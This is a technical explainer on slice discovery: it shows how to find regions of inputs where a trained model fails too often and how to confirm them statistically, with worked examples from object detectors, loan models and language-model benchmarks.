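# Finding and confirming weak regions in a trained model's performance

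## What counts as a weak region of a model's performance?

A weak region is a kind of input on which a model fails too often. Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its average score on a set of test inputs, but a model that gets 95% of them right can still fail on half of the inputs of one kind if that kind is rare. Researchers look for weak regions in image classifiers, language models, software agents, and the policies that steer robots and vehicles. The work goes by several names, including slice discovery, error analysis and fairness auditing. Its two standing problems are deciding what "too often" means and telling a real weakness from bad luck in the sample.

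In a self-driving car, the object detector is the software that finds and labels things in the camera image. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who suspects, after studying dash-cam photos, that the detector misses stop signs in snow. The company could then gather more footage in snowy places or delay the launch there. Both are expensive, so it matters whether the suspicion is true.

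Two published tests of object detectors in snow gave opposite results. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them on snow scenes from ACDC, a collection of driving images in bad weather. Average precision, a score that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it raises more false alarms, was 16 to 24% lower in snow than in clear weather. The score for cars barely fell, while the score for buses fell by 45 to 66%. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, also tested on ACDC, but their detector trained on all weathers scored higher in snow (47.0) than in clear weather (32.3). Training on snow can't fully explain this, because versions trained on clear scenes plus only fog, rain or night also scored higher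 in snow (37 to 41) than in clear weather (about 32). The more likely reason is that the clear images contained smaller objects and more of the difficult types. Mahin and colleagues took their clear-weather scores from a different dataset, with different streets. Because both comparisons vary more than the weather, they don't establish how snow itself affects a detector.

### Cases, regions and gaps

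A case is one test input or task on which the model's result can be scored. For a detector, it may be a photo or a single object in a photo. For a robot, it is an attempt at a task. For example, *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares fourteen robot policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases, with the environment changing in only one case of each pair.

A region is a set of cases that share a stated property, such as "snow" or "snow, at night". It is also called a slice, subgroup, segment or subdomain. A partition divides all the cases into regions that do not overlap. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds partitions at several levels for language models, splitting a benchmark into broad capabilities and each of those into narrower ones. Many methods don't use a partition, so their regions can overlap. In *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021), the same bank customer can belong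 to "young women" and to "young women with only a high-school education". Overlap is harmless as long as nobody counts overlapping weak regions as separate discoveries.

A region's gap is its error rate minus the error rate of the comparator, the set of cases it is compared with. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% wrong on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong on the others, a gap of 57.5 percentage points. The comparator there is the remaining cases. Johnson and colleagues instead compare a region with all the cases, including its own, which always gives a smaller gap. If a region holds a share *s* of the cases, its gap against all cases is (1 − *s*) times its gap against the rest. The long-chain questions made up half of the 160, so their gap against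 all cases is about 29 points.

### Three different claims

Calling a region weak may mean that the model does worse there than on the other cases, worse than some required level, or worse than another model does. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Comparing a region with the other cases shows a developer where errors concentrate. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) compares each region with its "counterpart", which is all the remaining data. A model that is equally bad everywhere has no weak region in this sense.

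If a weak region is one that falls below a required level, the whole model can be weak, or no part of it. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answers 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. In their method the user picks the threshold, so 49.1% may count as a weakness if the threshold is 60%, but does not if it is 40%. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, write the same idea as a group's average result minus a target, which is sometimes a fixed number and sometimes the model's own average. In an audit of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they looked for groups whose false-alarm rate was more than five points above the overall rate. A target like that brings the claim closer to a comparison with other cases.

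The comparison with an earlier version matters most when a developer is about to replace one model with another. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set a tolerance for each region and check whether the new model's score has dropped by more than that. A region's score can fall even if the average rises. Individual answers can also get worse, which Sheng and Lu (2026) call negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered "howler monkey". Flips in both directions can cancel out, so a region's error rate may stay the same while the individual answers in it change.

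Invented figures show how far the claims can diverge. Suppose a stop-sign detector faces 10,000 cases, and treat the rates as exactly known.

| Region | Cases | Error rate | Error on the remaining cases | Highest error allowed | Error of the earlier version | Worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1,000 | 8% | 3.0% | 10% | 16% | the other cases |
| No snow, near a school | 1,000 | 3% | 3.6% | 1% | 6% | the required level |
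| No snow, elsewhere | 8,000 | 3% | 5.5% | 5% | 2% | the earlier version |

Each region is weak in exactly one sense. The new version's average error rate is 3.5%, down from 3.8%, although it has become worse on four fifths of the cases. A team that looked only for regions worse than the rest would work on snow, where the detector already meets its requirement, and ignore the school streets.

### Why a definition needs a minimum gap and a minimum size

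No two regions have the same error rate, and with enough cases even a difference of a tenth of a point becomes detectable. A useful definition therefore sets a minimum gap, large enough to justify acting on. Published choices vary. Johnson and colleagues require a gap of 20 points of accuracy. Repantis and colleagues require 10, a figure they choose before looking at the errors in their second set of cases. By default, Ackerman and colleagues report regions that lie 4% below the lower end of the plausible range for the model as a whole. The right minimum depends on how much harm a failure does and how much effort a repair takes, and can't be derived from statistics alone.

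Size matters because each extra condition can only shrink a region, and someone who keeps adding conditions will end up with a handful of cases that all happen to be failures. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for debugging image models, treats the number of cases in a region as a sign of how well the region's error pattern will carry over to new data. Real subgroups are often small. The 78 patient groups in *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, have a median size of 308 patients, and the smallest has 30. The comparator needs a minimum size too. Repantis and colleagues had to drop a property shared by 141 of the 150 questions in one set, because only nine questions were left for comparison.

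A region below the minimum size has too few cases in the present data to support a conclusion, but it may still be important. If failures there would be serious, it makes sense to collect more cases.

### How much chance alone can do

The standard error measures how far an observed error rate typically strays from the true one. Score each case 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the true error rate is *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

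standard error = sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 50 cases and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is sqrt(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Observed rates fall within about two standard errors of the true rate some 95% of the time, so a region with a true error rate of 20% could show 10% or 30%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. In the ranges Ackerman and colleagues give for whole test sets, the plausible accuracy ran from 71 to 82% with 300 records and from 84.5 to 85.7% with 14,653. The formula assumes independent cases. A developer learns less from fifty frames of one snowy street than from frames of fifty different streets, so the real uncertainty in the first case is larger than the formula gives.

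The ACDC snow images contain only 68 buses. One of Mahin and colleagues' detectors, YOLOv8m, found 32% of them, compared with 55% of the 754 buses in the clear-weather test. The standard error of the snow figure is again about 5.7 points, so the 22-point difference is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few buses. But the calculation cannot rule out that the buses or streets differed between the two datasets.

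Statisticians have standard terms for such judgements. Suppose a detector misses 10% of stop signs outside snow and 10 of 50 in snow. The null hypothesis is that snow makes no difference, so the true miss rate in snow is also 10%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is the probability of 10 or more misses in 50, which is about 2.5%. (This treats the 10% as exactly known; formal tests allow for uncertainty in both miss rates.) By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. A p-value of 2.5% does not mean there is a 2.5% chance that snow makes no difference, because that chance also depends on how plausible an effect of snow was before the test.

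A test can give a false positive, reporting a weakness that does not exist, or a false negative, missing one that does. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. In the snow example, a tester with 50 cases and a 5% threshold needs at least 10 misses before reporting a weakness. If the detector's true miss rate in snow is 20%, twice the normal rate, the tester will see at least that many only 56% of the time, so the power is 56%. Power falls much further when the procedure must search several properties and then find the same pattern again. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues, with 80 cases for the search and 80 for the check, the procedure found and confirmed a true gap of 10 points in 3.3% of runs.

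When a test has low power, failing to find a weakness is poor evidence that a model is safe. Zhang and colleagues simulated an upgrade with 32 regions of 512 cases each, where one region had fallen slightly beyond its tolerance. A rule that approved the new model unless the data showed significant harm approved it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required positive evidence that every region was within tolerance.

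The same care applies when comparing performance with a required level. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests each planning policy on 200 runs per scenario, with a 5% limit on failures, or 10 runs. At 95% confidence, 16 or more failures show that the policy's true failure rate exceeds the limit, and 4 or fewer show that the policy complies. Any number from 5 to 15 is inconclusive.

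### From suspicion to repair

Dealing with weak regions takes four steps. A developer first divides the cases into regions, using one of many methods. The developer then screens the regions by measuring the error rate in each and picking out candidates, which are regions that look weak but haven't been confirmed. The cases used in these two steps form the discovery set. The third step is confirmation, in which the developer tests each candidate on the confirmation set, a separate set of cases that played no part in the search. The last step is repair, which is any change meant to remove the weakness, from new training data to a reworded prompt.

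*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this for language, vision and audio models. The system turns a suspicion into a written test with a minimum effect and freezes the test before running it. The verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and a repair goes ahead only if the diagnosis is supported. The repaired model must then beat the unchanged one on the same cases without unacceptable losses elsewhere. The system is less strict than the four steps in one respect, because it can test a diagnosis on the same cases that suggested it, and using a separate set is optional. It does reserve fresh cases for judging the repair.

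A team that acted on every suspected weak region without confirming it would often be repairing something that did not meet its own definition of a weakness. Johnson and colleagues showed groups of failures to 15 people with training in machine learning, who wrote down where they thought a detector was weak. The researchers could check 136 of these guesses on new images, and 70 of them (51%, standard error 4.3 points) met the 20-point minimum gap. Some of the groups were random failures included as a baseline. With the best search tool, the share was 73%. The guesses that failed were not all baseless, since a region with a true gap of 15 points fails a 20-point test, and each verdict rested on a small sample, sometimes as few as 15 images.

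A false diagnosis wastes money and time on collecting and labelling data for a region where the model had no weakness. Johnson and colleagues, citing earlier work rather than their own measurements, warn that trying to improve a model's performance on one group may lower it on others. For example, retraining a sign detector to fix a problem with snow that it never had could make it miss more signs in the rain.

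## Where do the suspected regions come from?

Some methods divide the cases using a list of known properties, and others form clusters that nobody has named. The methods differ most in whether they use the tested model's errors to draw the boundaries. A region drawn without them is error-blind, as when a developer decides to examine snow before looking at any results. If an algorithm instead searches for a boundary that encloses as many failures as possible, the region is error-shaped. Because an error-shaped region is chosen for its failures, its error rate on the cases used to find it is probably too high, and only fresh cases can show by how much.

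### Known properties

A bank's records already contain each customer's age and income, so a developer only has to choose which properties to use, group the cases by them and compute the error rate in each group. Numerical properties must first be divided into ranges. PiML's *WeakSpot*, a tool for checking models trained on tables of data, can divide them into ten ranges of equal width without using the errors. By default, it then flags any range that has at least 20 cases and an accuracy below the model's average accuracy divided by 1.1. For a model with an average accuracy of 82%, the cutoff is about 75%.

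Photos rarely come with such records, and since about 2024 researchers have used other models to supply them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conditions under which safety engineers expect a system to work. For pedestrians, these include age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels every pedestrian along each dimension. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label cases by any criterion the user writes down.

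Automatic labels contain mistakes, which can hide part of a performance gap. Suppose a detector misses 30% of signs in snow and 10% elsewhere. If only 70% of the images labelled "snow" really show snow, the observed miss rate under that label is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%. If 95% of the images labelled "no snow" are correct, the rate there is 11%. The measured gap is then 13 points instead of 20. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a formula that recovers the true 30% from these four numbers, but its simple form assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on the labeller's. Their experiments show that this assumption doesn't always hold. CLIP is less accurate on pedestrians who are poorly lit or partly hidden, and a detector probably is too.

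### Combinations of properties

A model may cope with snow and with darkness but fail when they coincide. Chung and colleagues searched such combinations in 2018, and Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made the search exhaustive. Their algorithm scores every single property, drops those with too few cases, joins the rest into pairs, then threes, and so on. Because extra conditions never add cases or errors, the algorithm can calculate the best score that any narrower region could reach, and skip whole families of combinations without missing a top-scoring one. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

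score = *α*(region's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*)(all cases / region's cases − 1)

With *α* = 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, a region with a tenth of the cases and twice the average error rate scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A region with a hundredth of the cases needs more than six times the average error rate to score above zero.

The possible regions are error-blind because they depend only on the properties, but the errors determine which few the developer sees. On US census data with 2.5 million records, SliceLine evaluated about 39,000 combinations of two or three properties. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because regions are usually large and people inspect the short list of results. That is reasonable for the census data, where the smallest allowed region has about 24,600 records and an error rate of 20% would have a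 standard error of 0.3 points. But for datasets of up to 3,200 cases, the default minimum is 32 cases, and the same error rate in a region that small would have a standard error of 7 points.

More recent tools apply the same search to images. Gannamaneni and colleagues run a version of SliceLine on labels produced by CLIP, and *HiBug2* builds combinations of image attributes, dropping those that match too few images.

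### Trees fitted to the errors

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as "Is the interest rate above 16%?" To find weak regions, a tool scores the trained model's error on each case and trains a tree to predict those errors. It tries the possible splits on the chosen properties and keeps the one that best separates high errors from low ones. It then splits each group again until it reaches a maximum depth or a minimum group size. The final groups are called leaves.

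PiML offers this as an alternative to equal ranges, using one or two properties and at most three levels of splits. Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance* checks similar data. It selects the properties that most affect the model's predictions and trains many small trees on two properties each. In its example with loan records, the weakest segment is loans with interest above 16.3%, where the model is right 63% of the time. Deepchecks computes that figure on the same records it used to train the tree.

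Such a tree produces a "weak" leaf even when the model has no weak region. Suppose a model fails on 80 of 400 cases purely at random, and each case has 20 yes-or-no properties, each unrelated to the failures and true of half the cases. An ordinary split leaves about 40 failures on each side, but the tree picks the most uneven of the 20 splits, which typically puts about 48 failures in one half. Splitting that half on the best of the remaining 19 properties isolates about 31 failures in 100 cases, and a third split isolates about 20 in 50.

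The leaf has an error rate of 40%, double the true rate, and three properties that people may try to explain. It easily passes PiML's default threshold and minimum size. In a region of 50 cases chosen in advance, 20 or more failures would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but this search normally finds a leaf with that many. Fifty fresh cases with the same three properties would contain about 10 failures.

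### Clusters of similar cases

When nobody has listed the relevant property, an algorithm can look for groups of similar cases where the model fails. It needs an embedding of each case, which is a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. The best-known method of this kind is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It embeds images and text in the same space, then fits clusters jointly to the embeddings, the correct answers and the model's predictions. A setting controls how much the errors influence the clusters. To name a cluster, *Domino* takes its average embedding, subtracts what is typical of the cluster's most common class, and searches thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result.

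Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 problems in which they knew the weak region. They had made some regions rare in the training data, tied others to a misleading correlation and given others wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the regions, 12 points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the name it ranked first was correct in 35 to 41% of problems, depending on the type of region. For regions caused by a correlation, simply grouping cases by correct answer and prediction worked better than Domino's clusters. The researchers warn that a tool like this can create a false sense of security, since the model may also fail in regions the tool misses.

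In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues look for high-error cases that are also similar to each other. They link each case to its nearest neighbours, then select a set of fixed size that combines high errors with many links inside the set. On 886 problems from the same benchmark, they compared this method with Domino and with PlaneSpot, a 2023 method that also clusters cases. For rare regions, 61% of the new method's ten highest-ranked cases belonged to the known weak region, compared with 53% for Domino and 18% for PlaneSpot. For regions caused by a correlation, the figures were 47%, 36% and 26%. The method needs only an error score for each case, so it also works for object detectors. But it always returns a set of the requested size, even if the failures are random.

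The quality of a cluster depends on the embedding. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that Domino's approach can backfire when the images differ greatly from the embedding model's training images. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead clusters cases by scores for recognisable concepts, which makes it easier to say what a cluster's members share.

### Capability trees for language models

Benchmark questions are text, so a language model can describe what each one requires. In Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree, a language model writes down the skill that each question tests, an embedding model turns these descriptions into numbers, an algorithm uses the numbers to split the questions repeatedly into smaller groups, and a language model summarises each group in words. None of these steps uses the evaluated model's errors. The method then tests, from the top of the tree down, whether accuracy in each group is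 significantly below the chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fail this test. Otherwise it might report "algebra" as a weakness when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models' results to build its tree, but only when choosing between proposed splits. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and reference answers, but no model's responses, and proposes ten ways to split the questions. The method then keeps the split that makes each model's scores most consistent within groups and separates the models most clearly, with a penalty for very uneven groups.

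Chen and colleagues took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built trees on half of them, and checked the trees on the other half. They measured how well the ranking of the weak groups held up with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, TIDE scored 0.80 to 0.94 for five models, while EvalTree scored 0.10 to 0.80 for the four models where they could calculate it. EvalTree did better on DROP, a reading test (0.50 to 1.00). So even a tree built without using the model's errors can yield weak groups that do not hold up on new questions, because someone still picks the worst groups. Each correlation may rest on only a few groups, which would make it unstable.

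TIDE is almost as stable when it doesn't use the scores. When Chen and colleagues chose at random among the same proposals, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the full method. But the full method found much weaker groups, with accuracy 13.6 points below average, compared with 1.5 points below for random choices.

### Concepts inside the model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its regions from a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, a type of network, translates this activity into a few active concepts from a dictionary of thousands, each with an automatically written label. For each concept, the method averages the concept's activity over the text for each question, then averages the model's scores across questions, giving more weight to those where the concept is more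 active. Each concept defines a region, so a question can belong to many regions to different degrees. The dictionary exists before anyone scores an answer, so the regions are error-blind.

For Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, the weakest concepts included politely refusing requests, dates and palindromes. Another was "image contrast adjustments in photo editing", although the model handles only text. The researchers found that image metadata and Photoshop scripts activated it. A concept may also score low only because it appears in the hardest questions, since the method does not adjust for difficulty. If the dictionary lacks a concept, the method cannot find a weakness in it.

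### Tasks that defeat the same models

When the same models fail two tasks, *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) treats this as a sign that the tasks require the same ability, even if they look unrelated. The main study uses 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and results from 18 models. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and recorded which models passed each one. The clustering relies mostly on this record and only slightly on the task's text. It produced 25 clusters, and GPT-5.4 read five examples from each to name it.

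Saban tested whether the clusters carry over to a new model by holding out one model at a time, rebuilding the clusters from the other 17, and trying to rank the held-out model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. The held-out model's own pass record therefore did not affect the cluster boundaries. Kendall's tau measures the ranking's accuracy as the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.81 with 50 tasks spread across the clusters and 0.34 with 50 random tasks. Ignoring ties, about 90% of pairs were in the right order with the spread-out tasks and 67% with the random ones.

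The cluster method's advantage held only for small samples. Sampling evenly from the six benchmarks, which needs no clusters, already reached 0.64 with 50 tasks. With 100 tasks it reached 0.76, slightly more than the cluster method's 0.74. The sampling rule requires at least three tasks per cluster, or 75 tasks for 25 clusters, so the 50-task samples can't have followed it unless the rebuilt sets had fewer clusters.

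The clusters are only candidates. Twelve models had no results on three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled in 55% of the pass-or-fail table with each model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gave 10 clusters rather than 25. The cluster names are also loose. In a check on an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 55% of sampled tasks fitted their cluster's name.

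Some of the failures may not be real, and clustering groups false failures together just as it does real ones. Saban counts 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, as "universal failures", yet Chen and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU at 89%. Different samples of questions could hardly explain that gap, so a scoring fault is more likely. In a separate set of 363 conversations, Saban found a cluster of 21 that GPT-5.4 almost always failed and four other models always passed. Saban attributes this cluster to the testing software.

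### Readability, coverage and unnamed weaknesses

The methods that produce the clearest descriptions are generally the least able to find something nobody thought of.

| Source of regions | Do errors shape the regions? | Readability | What it can miss | Can it find an unnamed weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known properties | No | High | Anything not on the list | No |
| Combinations of properties | No, but they decide the ranking | High with few conditions | Small regions and unlisted properties | Only new combinations |
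| Trees fitted to errors | Yes | High | Weaknesses outside the chosen properties | Only new ranges or pairings |
| Clusters of embeddings | Usually | Low without a good description | Differences the embedding does not capture | Yes |
| Capability trees | No in EvalTree, yes in TIDE | Fairly high | Failures unrelated to the skill or topic of a question | Yes, if a language model can describe it |
| Internal concepts | No | Varies with the label | Concepts missing from the dictionary | Yes |
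| Clusters by which models fail | Yes, through the models used to build them | Varies widely | Weaknesses peculiar to a new model | Yes |

Testing a stop-sign detector under a list of weather conditions would reveal a problem with snow but not one with stickers on signs. Clustering might group the stickered signs, but someone would still have to notice the stickers. Johnson and colleagues' study showed how unreliable people's guesses about what the examples in a cluster have in common can be.

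The two approaches work well in sequence. A developer can use clustering to find a suspected property, write it down ("signs with stickers") and apply that description to new images before looking at the detector's results on them. The region is then error-blind for the new images, whatever its origin. Yang and colleagues' approach can automate the labelling for text. But if the description misses what the failures had in common, the new cases will test a different region from the one clustering found.

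## How is one region tested against the rest?

Suppose a developer chose a region before seeing any results for it, and the model then fails more often there than on the remaining cases. The right test for that gap depends on the number of cases, whether each result is pass/fail or a score on a scale, and whether the cases are independent.

### An exact test for passes and failures

Ackerman and colleagues give an example from a dataset of German loan applicants. Their model classified 230 of 300 applicants correctly, or 76.7%. Among the 21 applicants with a particular credit-history code, it got 14 right, or 66.7%.

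The null hypothesis is that the code has nothing to do with the model's errors. If so, these 21 applicants are like 21 names drawn at random from the 300, and the probability of each result follows from counting the possible draws. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(300, 21) possible draws. A draw with exactly *x* correct cases takes *x* of the 230 that the model got right and 21 − *x* of the 70 that it got wrong, so

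P(*x* correct) = C(230, *x*) × C(70, 21 − *x*) / C(300, 21)

If a model gets *K* of *N* cases correct, the probability that *n* cases drawn at random without replacement include exactly *x* correct ones is C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*). This is the hypergeometric distribution. For a region of *n* cases, the p-value is the sum of these probabilities over the observed number of correct cases and every lower number.

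| Correct cases out of 21 | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| 13 | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 12 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 11 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

About one random group in five does as badly as this region. A random group would contain 16.1 correct cases on average, so the ten-point shortfall amounts to about two applicants. The shortfall would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the model got 12 or fewer right, which is about 20 points below its overall accuracy. But the result doesn't show that the model does as well in this region as elsewhere. If its true accuracy there were 67%, a sample of 21 would reach the threshold only about a quarter of the time.

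Ackerman and colleagues point out that the same accuracy is stronger evidence in a larger region. They give a p-value of about 4% for 28 correct out of 42, but that is the probability of 27 or fewer correct. A p-value must include the observed result, and the probability of 28 or fewer is 7.6%, so even the doubled region is not significant.

They used the test to filter the candidates from their searches. It removed 48 of the 80 candidates from one search of the loan data, but only 1 of 108 in the much larger census dataset. They call it an "initial sanity check", and it can't be more than that here because the searches picked these regions for their failures.

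### The z-test and intervals for small regions

For larger samples, a normal approximation gives nearly the same answer with less arithmetic. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates in the region and in the rest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of cases, and *p* the error rate over all cases. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

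In the loan example, the error rates are 33.3% in the region and 22.6% in the rest. The standard error is 9.6 points and *z* is 1.12, which gives a p-value of 13%, well below the exact 19%. The approximation treats the number of failures as if it could take any value, when it can only be a whole number. A standard correction moves the count half a case towards its expected value, which raises the p-value to 19.6%.

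The z-test needs independent cases, two groups that don't overlap, and enough data. A common rule is to have at least five expected failures and five expected successes in each group. The loan region falls just short, with 4.9 expected failures. Yang and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, whose one-sided form is the hypergeometric calculation above, but they compare each region with the entire dataset. If the region's own cases are included in both groups, the test loses power. For a region that holds half of all cases, this overlap lowers *z* by about 42%.

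A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be, so testers also report a confidence interval. The usual 95% interval for a gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × sqrt(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For the loan region, the interval runs from −10 to +32 points, so the model may be somewhat better on these applicants than on the others, or far worse.

Intervals of this kind are too narrow in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals for a single success rate that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. The method fails completely for a region of 20 cases with no failures, where the interval is 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With *z* = 1.96 and an observed error rate *p*, the Wilson interval is

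[*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × sqrt(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

For 20 cases without a failure, the formula gives a range of 0% to 16% for the failure rate. It pulls the estimate towards 50%, much as adding two failures and two successes to the data would.

### Shuffling the cases, and tests for continuous scores

A permutation test needs no formula for the distribution. The tester keeps every case's result, shuffles the labels "in the region" and "not in the region" among the cases, and computes the gap again. After *B* shuffles, of which *b* gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

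p-value = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement, so the p-value can't be zero. For passes and failures, going through every possible shuffle reproduces the hypergeometric result of 19.3%. Shuffling also works for almost any other score. It mainly requires that the labels would be interchangeable if the region made no difference. If the losses in a region are more spread out than elsewhere but have the same average, the labels are not interchangeable, and the test can wrongly indicate a weakness.

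Many models output probabilities, and a pass-or-fail score discards part of that information. Log loss keeps it. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so 90% costs 0.11, 50% costs 0.69 and 1% costs 4.6. To compare average losses, Chung and colleagues use Welch's t-test. With average losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂,

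*t* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / sqrt(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

The tester compares *t* with a t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal curve when there are few degrees of freedom:

degrees of freedom = (*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)² / [(*v*₁/*n*₁)²/(*n*₁ − 1) + (*v*₂/*n*₂)²/(*n*₂ − 1)]

Welch's t-test, unlike Student's, allows the two groups to have different variances, which suits comparing a small region with a large remainder. The cases must still be independent, and the averages should be roughly normally distributed. In a region of 20 cases, one confident mistake with a loss of 4.6 can violate the normality condition.

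### Why significance and size both matter

On the census data, Ackerman and colleagues' model was about 13 percentage points less accurate for people aged 33 to 64 than for everyone else (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹³). It was about 17 points less accurate for people with capital gains in a certain range (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶). The smaller gap has the far smaller p-value because the first region contains 8,538 people and the second only 122.

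An effect size measures the gap without regard to the number of cases. For error rates, the gap in percentage points already does this. Losses have no natural unit, so Chung and colleagues divide the difference by a typical standard deviation:

*d* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / sqrt((*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2)

The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Chung and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Its average loss is 0.41 for about 20,000 men and 0.22 for about 10,000 women, which gives *d* = 0.28. If the variances are equal, *t* equals *d* × sqrt(*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)), or about 23. With 20 men, 10 women and the same losses, *t* would be 0.7, which is far from significant. Chung and colleagues therefore report a region only if it passes a significance test and exceeds a minimum effect size.

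Cohen's labels are a poor guide to harm. A region with a 5% error rate, when the rest has 1%, has an effect size of only 0.24, although the model fails there five times as often. Pass/fail results are better reported as both error rates, the numbers of cases and an interval for the gap. The whole interval must lie above the minimum gap to show that the gap exceeds it. An interval that merely excludes zero shows only that some gap exists.

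### When the mix of classes affects the score

Suppose a medical classifier misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones in every region. Its error rate is 11% in a region where half the patients are sick and 3.8% in a region where a tenth are. The first region has a higher error rate, but the model is no worse there at recognising sick or healthy patients.

Precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick, ranks the two regions in the opposite order. It is 98% in the first region and 82% in the second, so a developer would pick a different "weak" region depending on the score used.

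ROC AUC depends less on the mix of sick and healthy patients. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the score becomes very noisy when one class is nearly absent. In a region with 24 sick patients and one healthy patient, it depends entirely on where the model ranked the healthy one.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SubROC* when they searched for regions with a low ROC AUC. On a large census dataset, a basic search returned five regions averaging 25 people each, about one of them from the rarer class. The regions' ROC AUC averaged 0.95 below that of the whole dataset, nearly the largest shortfall possible, but only one of the five passed a significance test.

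Siegl and colleagues test a region by comparing it with random subsets that have the same number of cases from each class. They first measure the region's shortfall on data that the search did not use, then draw 1,000 random subsets and compute each one's shortfall. The p-value is the proportion of subsets that do at least as badly as the region. It can be zero because they don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator. If a region has only one healthy patient, so does every random subset, and many of those subsets score badly too.

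When the search was changed to favour larger and more balanced regions, 99 of its 100 candidates in the census data passed the test. The top five had an average of 6,753 people and a shortfall of only 0.05. On a credit dataset with 690 records, which had to be split four ways, none of the 41 candidates passed.

A search that tests on matched groups can still miss a weak region if its score is sensitive to the class mix. Siegl and colleagues planted a weakness by reversing the model's ranking for 54 people. The modified search ranked this region first when it used ROC AUC, but missed it when it used a score based on precision.

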